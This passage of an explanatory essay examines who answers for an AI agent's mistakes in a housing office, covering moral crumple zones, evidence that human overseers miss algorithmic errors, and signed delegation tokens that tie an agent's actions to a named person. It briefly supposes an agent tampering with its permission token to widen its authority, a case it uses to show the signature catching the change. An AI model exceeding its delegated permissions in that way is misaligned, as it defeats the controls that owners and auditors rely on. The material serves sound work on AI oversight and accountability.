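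But an office can appoint an owner without deciding who caused a mistake. A ship's captain has duties to the passengers even if someone else left a valve open. Similarly, the product manager can have a duty to find the fault, correct it and report it, even if the supplier was mostly to blame. Investigators can then divide the blame, and the office can seek compensation from the supplier. The arrangement becomes unfair only if the office treats having a named owner as a reason to stop investigating.

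A person named as responsible for an automated system can be blamed for outcomes they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest to such a system with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. Public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

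A 2018 case fits the pattern closely. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking at her phone. American accident investigators criticised both her and Uber, which they said had done too little to assess risks, supervise its drivers and keep them from becoming complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

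The housing caseworker is in the same position. The trace includes her staff number and her six seconds, but may not include the decision to give her 400 drafts a day. A more detailed log could make her look guiltier. The office can reduce this danger by also recording who set the workload, who designed the approval screen and what that screen displayed. It should also name an owner who controls these things. Neither step protects the caseworker if her managers are determined to blame her, but the records give her evidence for her defence.

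### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

Ben Green's objection applies even when nobody is looking for a scapegoat. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee algorithms. He concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They judge the quality of algorithms' advice poorly, following bad advice and overriding good advice. Worse, the promise of human oversight lets governments adopt faulty algorithms they could not otherwise defend, and gives the agency and the supplier someone else to blame.

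Later experiments mostly support him. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Each gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. Still, even specialists missed many errors when looking directly at the evidence.

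The housing caseworker's task is easier in one respect, because comparing two dates takes no expertise. But she can only do it if both dates are on her screen and she thinks to compare them.

Adding a person may also make a good system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to help. An office should therefore find out which decisions its caseworkers make better than the agent, and have them spend their time on those.

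Overseers do not reliably prevent discrimination either. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one application at a time has little chance of noticing a pattern across hundreds.

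The same problem may arise with human advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The caseworker might therefore accept a junior colleague's draft as readily as the agent's.

Green would require more of institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public could then review both. The housing office could gather such evidence by mixing test drafts with known faults into the caseworkers' ordinary work. If they caught 30 of 50 test drafts based on old records, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. At that rate, if 20 of every 1,000 real drafts had this fault, about eight would still go out.

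Existing records can help too. Ojewale and colleagues, who describe a hypothetical medical assistant called NoteAssist, suggest checking how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unchanged. A very high rate might mean that the drafts were excellent or that nobody was reading them, and the office could use test drafts to find out which.

These findings weaken the case for naming an approver or an overseer much more than the case for naming an owner. The product manager can be useful without catching the mistake in this claim, as long as she learns of it, finds the other claims it affected and changes the system. She might respond to the 60% result by having ordinary code reject old records, which would be more reliable than asking caseworkers to concentrate harder.

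### Linking an agent's action to a person

An owner can't answer for an agent if nobody can tell which agent acted. Many organisations let agents use accounts that belong to other software or to their staff. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports Cloud Security Alliance figures in which 43% of organisations relied on shared accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under a person's identity, and 68% could not reliably tell an agent's activity from a person's in their logs. The figures come from surveys that security companies sponsored and that used different methods, so they are a rough guide at best.

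If the housing agent logged in as the caseworker, the payroll bureau's records would show that she had requested the income figure herself. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a named owner and a business purpose. It also recommends permissions that expire quickly and logs that show both the agent and the person it acted for.

A signed delegation token can carry that information from one system to another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building such tokens on the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. One token would identify the user, another would identify the agent, and a third would state what the user had allowed the agent to do. For the housing agent, the third might contain the following.

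| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The housing office's login system |
| On whose behalf | Staff number 31, the product manager |
| Agent | Housing agent, deployment 12 |
| Permitted actions | Look up incomes, draft refusals |
| Expires | 2 June, 18:00 |
| Signature | A code made with the issuer's secret key |

The agent sends the token with its request for an income figure. The payroll tool checks the signature with the issuer's public key, confirms that the token has not expired and covers income lookups, and saves the token's identifier in the log. An agent that changed "draft refusals" to "send refusals" in the token would invalidate the signature.

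If the agent passes part of its work to another agent, a new token can list both. RFC 8693, an existing internet standard for exchanging tokens, allows such nested lists. Under the standard, the receiving system must base its access decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. An auditor could still use the list to reconstruct the chain of agents if each company had passed it on.

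Tokens are good at enforcing limits. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent had permission to issue refunds under $25. The system allowed an $18 refund and blocked a $40 one, regardless of what the model had concluded. Because the limit was set outside the model, the record could show who had set it and that it had worked. Neely thinks an agent that only books meetings doesn't need such records, but wants them once an agent spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises a customer.

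The housing agent, however, did nothing its token prohibited. It had permission to look up the income and draft the refusal, and every signature would have been valid. Nian and colleagues observe that research on delegation covers who may act, but that tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved. A token also can't show that the product manager understood the permission she gave, or that she was the person using her account.

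A valid token also doesn't mean that the person named in it looked at the decision. If every run carried staff number 31, the product manager's name would be on thousands of refusals she never saw. An investigator who took her name as a sign of personal approval would make her another crumple zone. The log should therefore record who granted the permission separately from who approved the particular refusal, if anyone did.

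The Australian law firm Thomson Geer warns that an AI agent's authority is harder to see, verify or challenge than a human agent's, but that people who deal with the AI agent may reasonably assume it has authority to act. A claimant who receives a message from the housing agent can't inspect its token. She is better served by a decision letter that names the responsible post and gives a telephone number that a person answers.

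### Giving the responsibility to another agent

An office that uses several agents could also make one of them responsible for safety. The housing office, for instance, might have a second agent check the age of all evidence before the first drafts a refusal. This could catch some old payroll records before they reach the caseworker.

If the second agent missed the February date, though, the claimant would have nobody new to hold to account. The harness assigns the agent's role through text in the model's input, and the next run might give the role to a different model. The agent could write an apology, but it couldn't pay the arrears, lose its job or promise on the office's behalf not to repeat the mistake. The product manager would still have to explain why she had relied on that agent for the check.
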